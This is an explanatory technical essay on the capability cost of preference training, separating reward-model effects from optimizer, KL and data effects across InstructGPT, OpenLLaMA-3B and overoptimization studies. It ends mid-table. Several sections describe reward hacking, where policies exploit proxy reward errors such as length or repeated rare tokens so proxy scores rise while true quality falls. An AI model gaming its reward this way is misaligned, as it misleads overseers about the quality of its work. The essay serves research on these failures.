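# Measuring how much of the capability cost of preference training comes from the reward model rather than the optimizer

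## What a capability cost is and why its cause is hard to identify

Preference training is the stage of building a chat assistant in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people, or AI models standing in for people, prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Preference training can make the model worse at things it could do before. For example, a model may become more polite but score lower on school mathematics. The capability cost is the size of that drop on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). Researchers often call it the alignment tax, and reports of it go back at least to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022.

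Knowing that a model got worse is much easier than knowing why. Preference training has several components, developers usually change more than one at a time, and two of them interact in a way that can make a seemingly fair comparison misleading.

### How preference training works

The standard recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers show the model example answers and train it to reproduce them, which teaches it to respond to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the early version of this step at roughly 10,000 examples. The resulting model is the starting point for everything afterwards. It also serves as the reference policy, the fixed model from which developers measure later drift. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning word for the model in training: a rule that gives every possible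 answer to a prompt some probability.)

Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that this format is used because judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired contests:

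P(annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between the two rewards means that annotators choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.13 at a gap of 2. The loss depends only on the gap, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward.

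In the last step the policy itself changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

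The optimizer is the procedure that updates the policy to increase this objective. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network, the value function, predicted. It clips each update so that once an answer's probability has changed enough in one round, the update does not move it further. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and rates each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

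Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on stored comparisons between pairs of answers. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these comparisons, with β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) as an implicit reward, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

Best-of-N does not train the policy. It draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept answers still follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, so best-of-N also has a KL divergence, commonly given as log N − (N − 1)/N. That comes to 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, which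 has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when every answer is improbable, as with long free-form text, but it can be far off for a question whose answer is one letter.

### Defining the cost, and the reward model's part in it

Write S for the score on some capability benchmark. The capability cost is then a function of three choices:

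cost(reward, optimizer, β) = S(reference policy) − S(policy trained with that reward, optimizer and β)

A positive number means the model got worse. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use the same subtraction, averaged over five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. The baseline determines which training stages the cost covers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts from the score of the pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning, so its figure can include the effects of SFT, which a cost measured from the reference policy excludes.

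The capability cost also depends on the starting model and the amount of training. Kim and colleagues ran DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 76.86 to 71.44, a cost of 5.42 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the same comparisons, lost 1.49. When they trained the Llama model on a random 5% of the pairs, the cost was 1.08. Any comparison of rewards or optimizers therefore has to keep the starting model and the amount of training fixed. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a variant of DPO lowered the score by 30 points on a task labelled router and by 3.52 on one labelled json.

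The reward model's part is a contrast between two training runs:

reward model's part = cost(learned reward, optimizer, β) − cost(trusted reward, optimizer, β)

Experimenters can estimate the reward model's contribution by changing only the reward. In a hypothetical example, if a policy loses 6 points when trained on a learned reward and 4 points when trained on a trusted one, the learned reward accounts for 2 points and the other 4 need another explanation. Experimenters call the trusted score the gold reward and the one used in ordinary training the proxy reward. They can also keep the reward fixed and change only the optimizer. The two parts need not add up to the total loss, since a bad reward may do more damage under one optimizer than under another.

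The contrast measures different quantities depending on what the trusted "gold" reward represents. If it represents what annotators really prefer, the contrast measures only the reward model's mistakes about those preferences. If it instead checks that the answer to a mathematics problem is right, the contrast also includes every way in which annotators' tastes differ from correctness. It is easy to report one of these quantities under the name of the other.

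### Five places a cost can come from

An accurate reward model can cause a capability cost if the annotators it learns from do not reward the capability. If the people who compare answers like short, friendly replies and skip over the arithmetic, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will still push the policy away from careful working. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) makes a similar argument from economics, proving in an idealized setting that a model concentrated on one weighting of several qualities becomes less useful to anyone who weights them differently. This is a theorem rather than a measurement, but it does not require an error anywhere in the pipeline. Annotators also differ from one another in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the preferences a reward model learns depend on whom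 the developers hired.

The reward model also adds errors of its own. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and may reward a feature that was merely correlated with good answers. *Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in the same book, gives two examples: long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens whose repetition happens to raise the score.

The optimizer can also affect the capability cost. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective above. Two optimizers with the same reward and the same β can stop at different policies, and one may have lost more capability than the other.

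The strength of the KL penalty is a separate choice with a large effect. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO, looser penalties consistently gave higher rewards and larger departures from the original policy. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), found that human ratings were best with KL coefficients around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

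The last possible cause is the choice of training prompts. The reward and the KL penalty are applied only on these prompts, so neither directly limits drift on other kinds of prompt. Even so, Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks even though its developers ran reinforcement learning only on mathematics prompts. Kim and colleagues sorted their preference pairs into five equal groups by how strongly the reference policy already favored one of the two answers, then trained a separate policy on each group. The capability cost was 0.08 points for the most evenly balanced group and 3.48 for the most lopsided. In DPO, the pairs combine prompts, answers and annotators' choices, so this result shows that the data matter but not which of the three caused the difference.

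Lambert calls it an open research question which kinds of error cause the familiar failures of over-optimized chat models. Comparing benchmark scores after training with two reward models may not answer it, even with the same optimizer, prompts and β, because the same β can constrain the optimizer more under one reward model than under the other.

### The scale of the rewards

The objective has an exact solution. The steps are short, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets them out. Put the reward and the penalty under one average, taken over answers from the policy:

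average of [ r − β log(policy / reference) ]

Now pull out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β × average of log( policy / (reference × exp(r/β)) )

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It only needs dividing by its sum over all answers, Z, and the expression then becomes −β × KL(policy ‖ ideal policy) + β log Z, where

ideal policy = reference × exp(r/β) / Z

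The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so no optimizer can do better than to match the ideal policy.

The reward and β appear in that formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change this policy.

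Suppose the reference policy has two possible answers to a benchmark question, a correct but plain one with probability 80% and a wrong but charming one with probability 20%. Reward model A scores the charming answer 1 point higher, and reward model B scores it 2 points higher. Both models rank the answers identically, so they would score the same on any test of ranking accuracy. With β = 1, model A multiplies the odds of the charming answer by e (about 2.72) and model B multiplies them by e² (about 7.39).

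| Reward model | β | Correct answers | Capability cost | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | – | 80.0% | – | 0 |
| A (gap of 1) | 1 | 59.5% | 20.5 points | 0.11 |
| B (gap of 2) | 1 | 35.1% | 44.9 points | 0.47 |
| B (gap of 2) | 2 | 59.5% | 20.5 points | 0.11 |

At β = 1, the capability cost is 24 points higher with B than with A, but this difference comes from the reward units and disappears when β is raised to 2 for B. An experimenter who ran both models only at β = 1 might well conclude that B is the worse reward model.

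The same example shows that a policy can lose capability even when the reward model is accurate. If annotators choose the charming answer 73% of the time, Model A's gap of 1 is exactly right, and the policy still loses 20.5 points.

Reward models differ in scale for several reasons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. If two groups of annotators have the same tastes but one is more careless, its comparisons will yield smaller gaps. Overfitting has the opposite effect. When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so further training can increase the scale without changing which response in any pair scores higher. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which predicted preference probabilities move towards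 1.

Many implementations adjust for reward scale, but in different ways. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers shifted their rewards to average zero on human-written examples. A shift makes scores easier to read but doesn't change the ideal policy, so it doesn't remove the confound. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists stronger adjustments found in PPO code, such as rescaling rewards to a standard deviation of 1 before training starts, or rescaling them again within every batch. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a KL coefficient of 0.04, with rewards normalized by a running mean, and reports that the KL penalty was enough to counter the alignment tax on benchmarks other than code and mathematics "with this specific reward model". That qualification matters because coefficients of 0.04 and 0.02 from different projects cannot be ranked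 as tighter and looser until someone has checked the units of the rewards.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so doubling all the rewards leaves its advantages unchanged. A uniform change in reward scale therefore no longer confounds the comparison. But the division also removes information about the size of the gap between answers, even when that size is meaningful. A prompt whose answers score 0.50 and 0.51 affects the update as much as one whose answers score 0 and 10. The same KL coefficient, such as β = 0.05, also has a different strength relative to the reward under GRPO than under a PPO implementation that uses raw rewards.

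### Matching on beta or matching on KL

Two kinds of comparison are therefore possible. One matches runs on the coefficient β. Their capability costs show what would happen if a team swapped one reward model for another and kept its other settings the same, which is useful to know in practice. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the reward favours from the effect of how strongly it favours it.

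Runs matched on measured KL have drifted equally far from the reference policy. Experimenters can match runs by tuning β separately for each reward model, or by using an adaptive coefficient that keeps the KL near a target during training. OpenAI's book-summarizing team did an informal version of this, choosing β ad hoc to get a KL in a range they considered reasonable. In the table, A at β = 1 and B at β = 2 are matched, and comparing them correctly shows no difference.

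Matching on KL is the better way to test whether one reward points in a more harmful direction than another, because KL measures how far the policy moves but not in which direction. When two reward models produce the same KL but different capability costs, the difference comes from the direction of the drift. If the charming answer in the example had also been correct, the policy would have moved just as far, at a KL of 0.11, but the benchmark score would not have changed. Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept its capabilities, which is sensible as a rule of thumb.

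Matching policies by KL also has weaknesses. Experimenters usually measure KL on the training prompts, and two policies with equal KL there may have drifted by different amounts on a benchmark. Matching also removes differences in reward scale, even when they are informative, as when one group of annotators was more consistent. It also works poorly across some optimizers. Lambert notes that PPO reaches a much higher KL than best-of-N does. By the usual formula, best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a KL of 10, so a matching best-of-N run may be impractical for heavily trained policies.

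An equal ratio of reward to β also doesn't guarantee an equal result with a real optimizer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this with reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the reference policy. Each reset multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the ideal policy is the same as for a single run with β/k. In the experiments, the proxy reward was about the same either way, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Because the two procedures have the same reward model and the same ideal policy, the difference in true reward comes from the optimizer.

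## The OpenLLaMA-3B experiments: costs that rise with reward

InstructGPT is the best-known early case of a model losing capabilities in preference training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with SFT, reward modeling and PPO, using customer prompts and rankings by about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the resulting model, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* names four: SQuAD (questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic using a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description) and French-to-English translation.

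These scores are for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 and BLEU both measure how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
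| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Some of these losses came from SFT rather than PPO. Of the 17.8 points lost on SQuAD, about 3.9 were lost by the end of SFT. On HellaSwag, the SFT model had already lost 5 points and the PPO model scored 1.8 points higher than the SFT model, so the capability cost measured from the SFT model is negative. This split is approximate because PPO didn't start from exactly the SFT model in the table. That model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO's starting model was trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

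The last column comes from a variant called PPO-ptx. Alongside each PPO update, OpenAI's researchers added an update that made ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data more probable. This removed the SQuAD loss and most of the others, and the contractors liked the model about as much as before. The reward model was the same in both columns, so a developer can evidently remove much of the capability loss without changing the reward model. The reward model may still have caused the losses, because extra training on old material could repair damage from any source.

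The researchers also tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the default, sharply reduced the reward but did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Results were similar whether the penalty measured drift from PPO's starting model or from GPT-3. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data are critical for keeping these abilities. This makes sense because the penalty acts only on customers' prompts, few of which resemble a reading test.

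The KL test may also have failed because the loss on SQuAD came before PPO. At this size, the SFT model had already fallen from 58.86 to 46.62, and the PPO model scored slightly higher, at 48.11. Limiting drift during PPO can hardly prevent an earlier loss, so the failed test is weaker evidence about PPO than it seems.

### One reward model and ten rounds of training

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues studied the problem on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. At 3 billion parameters, it is small enough to train many times. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured every capability loss relative to the fine-tuned model. The preference data were the HH-RLHF comparisons that Kim and colleagues also used. One reward model trained on these comparisons supplied the scores.

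Their main algorithm was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which turns best-of-N into a training method. In each round, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. The fine-tuned model then generated the answers for the next round. A full run had ten rounds.

This procedure has no KL penalty, and the policy's drift can build up quickly. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-32 distribution perfectly, the second round would pick the best of 32 answers that were each already the best of 32, which is the same as best-of-1,024. By the usual formula, the KL divergence would rise from 2.50 after one round to 5.93 after two. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples copies the distribution only roughly, but each round still starts from a new policy.

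The benchmarks fell into three groups:

- Common sense: ARC (school science questions), RACE (English exam passages) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), all scored by accuracy.
- Reading comprehension: SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1.
- Translation: French to English from the 2014 WMT competition, scored by BLEU.

During training, the reward rose from about 5 to about 6.75. Reading comprehension fell steadily within a range of roughly 17 to 11 F1 points, and translation fell within a range of roughly 30 to 5 BLEU points. Common-sense accuracy rose and then fell, but stayed between about 53.8% and 54.8%, a change small enough that it would need repeated runs to confirm. If the pattern is real, the same reward model and the same updates improved one ability for a while as they damaged two others, so the relationship between reward and capability differs from one capability to another.

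The reading and translation losses may partly reflect wordier answers rather than lost ability. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced). If the reference answer is two words long, a model that gives just those two words scores 1. A model that puts them inside a friendly ten-word sentence has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.33, even though it has understood the passage equally well. Training on chat preferences could easily encourage the second kind of answer. Multiple-choice accuracy is much less sensitive to wordiness, and it barely changed. Real forgetting could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

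### Comparing remedies at the same reward

Almost anything that keeps a model close to its starting point reduces forgetting, including not training it. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each remedy at several strengths and plotted benchmark scores against reward. One remedy is better than another if it preserves more capability at the same reward.

Early stopping used the models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Weight penalties limited how far the model's parameters moved from their starting values, and knowledge distillation, a related method, penalized changes in its output probabilities. LoRA restricted training to small added matrices instead of the full set of parameters. All of these methods reduced the capability cost, but they also reduced reward somewhat.

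Replay, the counterpart of OpenAI's pretraining mix, used between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as preference-training data. Weight averaging did better than replay on common sense and translation but worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that the replayed sample was too small. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data contain 1.2 trillion tokens (word pieces), and even the largest replay set was well under 1% of that, so it may have included almost no examples of some abilities.

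For PPO, they tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients prevented some of the forgetting, but weight averaging kept more of the reading score at the same reward.

Weight averaging is also the simplest of the remedies. It needs no further training. The researchers took each parameter's value before and after preference training and blended the two:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

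Varying α from 0 to 1 gives a curve of models from a single training run. This curve was better than those of nearly all the other methods.

Their explanation starts with a simplified classifier that relies on n weak features, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy increases with (1 − p)√n. Averaging two such classifiers, trained on similar tasks and sharing m features, changes this quantity to (1 − p) × √2 × n/√(n + m). If they share every feature, m equals n and averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the result is as good as one classifier with 2n features, since varied features are less likely to all fail at once. Averaging also doesn't help when the two tasks are unrelated.

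A language model is very different from this toy classifier, but the theory suggests that averaging should help most in the layers near the input, which represent words and other basic features that both chatting and reading tests need. To test this, the researchers divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the reading score, including in models trained by PPO and DPO. They then built a version with a separate mixing ratio for each block, chosen to keep the reward high, which again improved on plain averaging. Using six or nine blocks instead of three worked slightly less well, because reading comprehension fell even though the reward rose.

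For the question of causes, I think of no result in the paper as more useful than the one about the first eight layers.

Some of the lost reading ability came back while the reward rose, so at least part of the loss was not needed for the higher reward. That part came from how training changed the weights, and a developer could undo it without changing the reward model.

### PPO, DPO and larger models

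The PPO runs show that the optimizer can fail independently of the reward model. In theory, a smaller KL coefficient should always allow a higher reward. Lin and colleagues found this to be true between 0.3 and 0.05. Below 0.05, they saw the model collapse before reaching its best reward across more than 20 runs, suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. They could sometimes get further without changing the reward model by going back three rounds and restarting PPO's value function from scratch.

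At the same reward, rejection sampling kept more capability than DPO, but the researchers also describe DPO as causing less alignment tax than other algorithms. Both can be true because DPO stopped at a lower reward and so had less opportunity to reduce capability. The researchers warn that comparing at equal reward is unfair to DPO, which never optimizes the reward model's score directly.

Rejection sampling also used a learning rate (the size of each update step) ten times that of PPO and DPO, and PPO started after an extra round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The gaps between the three curves therefore reflect differences in the whole training setup, including the choice of algorithm.

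The extension to larger models used Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model that other developers had made by applying DPO to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Here GPT-4 judged the models by comparing their answers with its own. Averaging with separate ratios for each block raised Zephyr's win rate from 8.10% to 9.32%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23 and common sense from 66.34 to 66.55. A second Zephyr model, built on Google's Gemma-7B, also improved on all four measures, mostly by smaller margins. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the OpenLLaMA result came only from quirks in one reward model's scoring.

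### Why the curve cannot assign the cost

Within a single run, the reward, the number of updates and the distance from the starting model all increase together, so the main curve can't show whether pursuing the reward causes the loss. Suppose that every round of fine-tuning lowered F1 by 0.6 points, no matter which answers the reward model preferred, and raised the reward by 0.175. After ten rounds, the reward would have gone from 5 to 6.75 and reading comprehension F1 from 17 to 11. This roughly matches the observed curve, even though the reward model's preferences do no harm in this example.

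A reward model that gave low scores to short, exact answers would produce the same curve, and so would an optimizer that made needlessly large changes to the weights. Early stopping can't distinguish these explanations, because it only picks an earlier point on the same path. Changing the KL coefficient can't either, because a tighter limit lowers both the reward and the drift. Separating them would require a second reward, and Lin and colleagues trained against only one. DPO used no reward model, and the Zephyr comparison changed the base model, the preference data and the judge at once.

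The study also has no gold reward. Its equations refer to a "ground-truth reward function", but the scores in the OpenLLaMA experiments come from the learned reward model, so the curve can't show whether the later rounds improved the answers or exploited the reward model's mistakes. The study also didn't match models by KL divergence, so weight averaging may do well because it changes the direction of drift or because it reaches the same reward with less drift.

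The experiments show that the capability cost at a given reward can vary. For most of the remedies, the researchers reused the same stored set of winning answers, so the reward model and the training examples stayed constant while the method of updating the weights changed. The capability cost still differed between methods, so the optimizer affects it, but the experiments don't measure how much of it comes from the reward model.

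### The size of the cost in newer models

More recent measurements vary a great deal. Kim and colleagues (2026) averaged the declines after DPO over several kinds of benchmark, so their results aren't directly comparable with a fall in F1. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. They also ranked preference pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. Training on the fifth with the smallest differences lowered scores by 0.38 points, while training on the middle fifth lowered them by 1.77. They argue that DPO adds up its signal over every token, so a large difference in length can obscure the difference in quality.

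An average can also hide forgetting. If a model forgets the answers to ten questions but learns the answers to ten others, its score doesn't change. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these losses and gains separately. When base models went through instruction tuning or SFT combined with reinforcement learning, forgetting was low to moderate overall, and the gains in mathematics and logic were moderate to large. These stages include more than preference training, so the gains may come from other parts of training. However, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work by Munjal and colleagues in which base models outperformed their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks.

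Harmon also found that model merging, which includes weight averaging, did not reliably reduce forgetting. The success of averaging on OpenLLaMA and Zephyr may therefore depend on the models and the kind of training.

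## Replacing human judgment with a known reward

Lin and colleagues had no gold reward to check whether higher scores meant better answers. People could have judged the answers, but checking many reward models at many points in training would take an enormous number of judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. Its score is the gold reward, and within the experiment it is correct by definition. They worked at OpenAI with InstructGPT's prompts and models, in five steps:

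1. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model.
2. They sampled pairs of answers from a policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and they learned only from which answer had won, never from the gold scores themselves.
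4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, using either PPO or best-of-N.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

Experimenters can measure the proxies' mistakes on the answers the policy currently gives. They can also make a proxy worse on purpose, by shrinking it or training it on less data, without changing the optimizer.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a variant from Anthropic that keeps human judgments. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. This exposes errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on. It can't expose an error that both reward models learn, such as a bias toward long answers, because the error raises both scores.

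### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In the OpenAI experiments the proxy reward kept rising as optimization went on, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold reward well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average reward to zero. Then

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

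PPO: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimizer and the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Roughly, a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and its predictions held for N up to 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

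The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold reward is a²/(4b). One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum reward, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The fitted constants appear only in graphs, but with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4, with a gold reward of 1.

| N | KL | Gold reward |
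|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these constants, drawing 60,000 answers per prompt is about as good as drawing four. A proxy with half the b would have a peak twice as high, at four times the KL. For PPO, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward. Selecting harder for proxy reward still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy reward. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues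 think this happens mainly because the policy starts giving answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

This complicates attributing the capability loss to either the reward model or the optimizer. The mistake is in the reward model, but it does no damage until an optimizer trains the policy to produce the answers that the reward model misjudges.

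### What moves the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. With best-of-N, *a* and *b* both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. With PPO, the same value of *a* fit every size and only *b* changed, so the larger proxies' advantage appeared mainly late in training.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold reward, while using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

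Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. The most surprising result is that adding one raised the proxy reward the policy reached at a given KL, but not the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, as ending the run sooner would have done. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings.

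According to Lambert, PPO used about ten times as much KL as best-of-N, and some of a policy's drift may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization done by different optimizers. The two optimizers look more similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO still reached a higher peak.

Other kinds of training produce similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

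### A limit set by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

A simple selection problem explains the formula. If the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Since best-of-N has a KL of roughly log N, a budget of K allows a choice among about e^K answers, for a gain of about σ√(2K). The comparisons also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. The most anyone can do with them is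 pick the best of those 2M. Once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing more and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

The second limit holds for every optimizer because the proof makes no assumption about how the policy uses the comparisons. Some of the shortfall in gold reward therefore comes from the preference data, and improving PPO could not remove that part.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that reward with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit about equally well, so the exact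 shape is less certain than the general pattern of slow growth. Across the tested range, a 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%.

In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal policy for a given reward and KL coefficient. Neither method trains a policy. The results show how far a reward model's limited data can hold back a nearly ideal optimizer, but they don't measure any damage that PPO or GRPO might add.

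### Changing the reward model, the optimizer or both

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers even after training on unlimited comparisons. If the model isn't flexible enough to match the true reward everywhere, the best fit to the answers it was trained on is generally not the best fit to those the policy gives later.

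Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the original comparisons partway through training, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This requires no new labels. They tested it on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the human summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time after PPO with two refits.

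The method also changes the optimizer, because after each refit it measures KL from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts separately, with one run each. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came with a change that did not alter the reward model. This split is rough, since a version with a single refit reached only 68.6%.

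The weights may also contribute little to the effect of refitting. To keep them stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Training the reward model again without the weights might have had a similar result.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) show more directly how the two causes interact. They further trained an ordinary reward model to give low scores to the answers that best-of-64 selected, while still requiring it to predict the original comparisons. The resulting "pessimistic" model should give an answer a high score only when the comparisons support it. They then used PPO to train policies on TL;DR against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty.

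| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL with penalty | KL without penalty |
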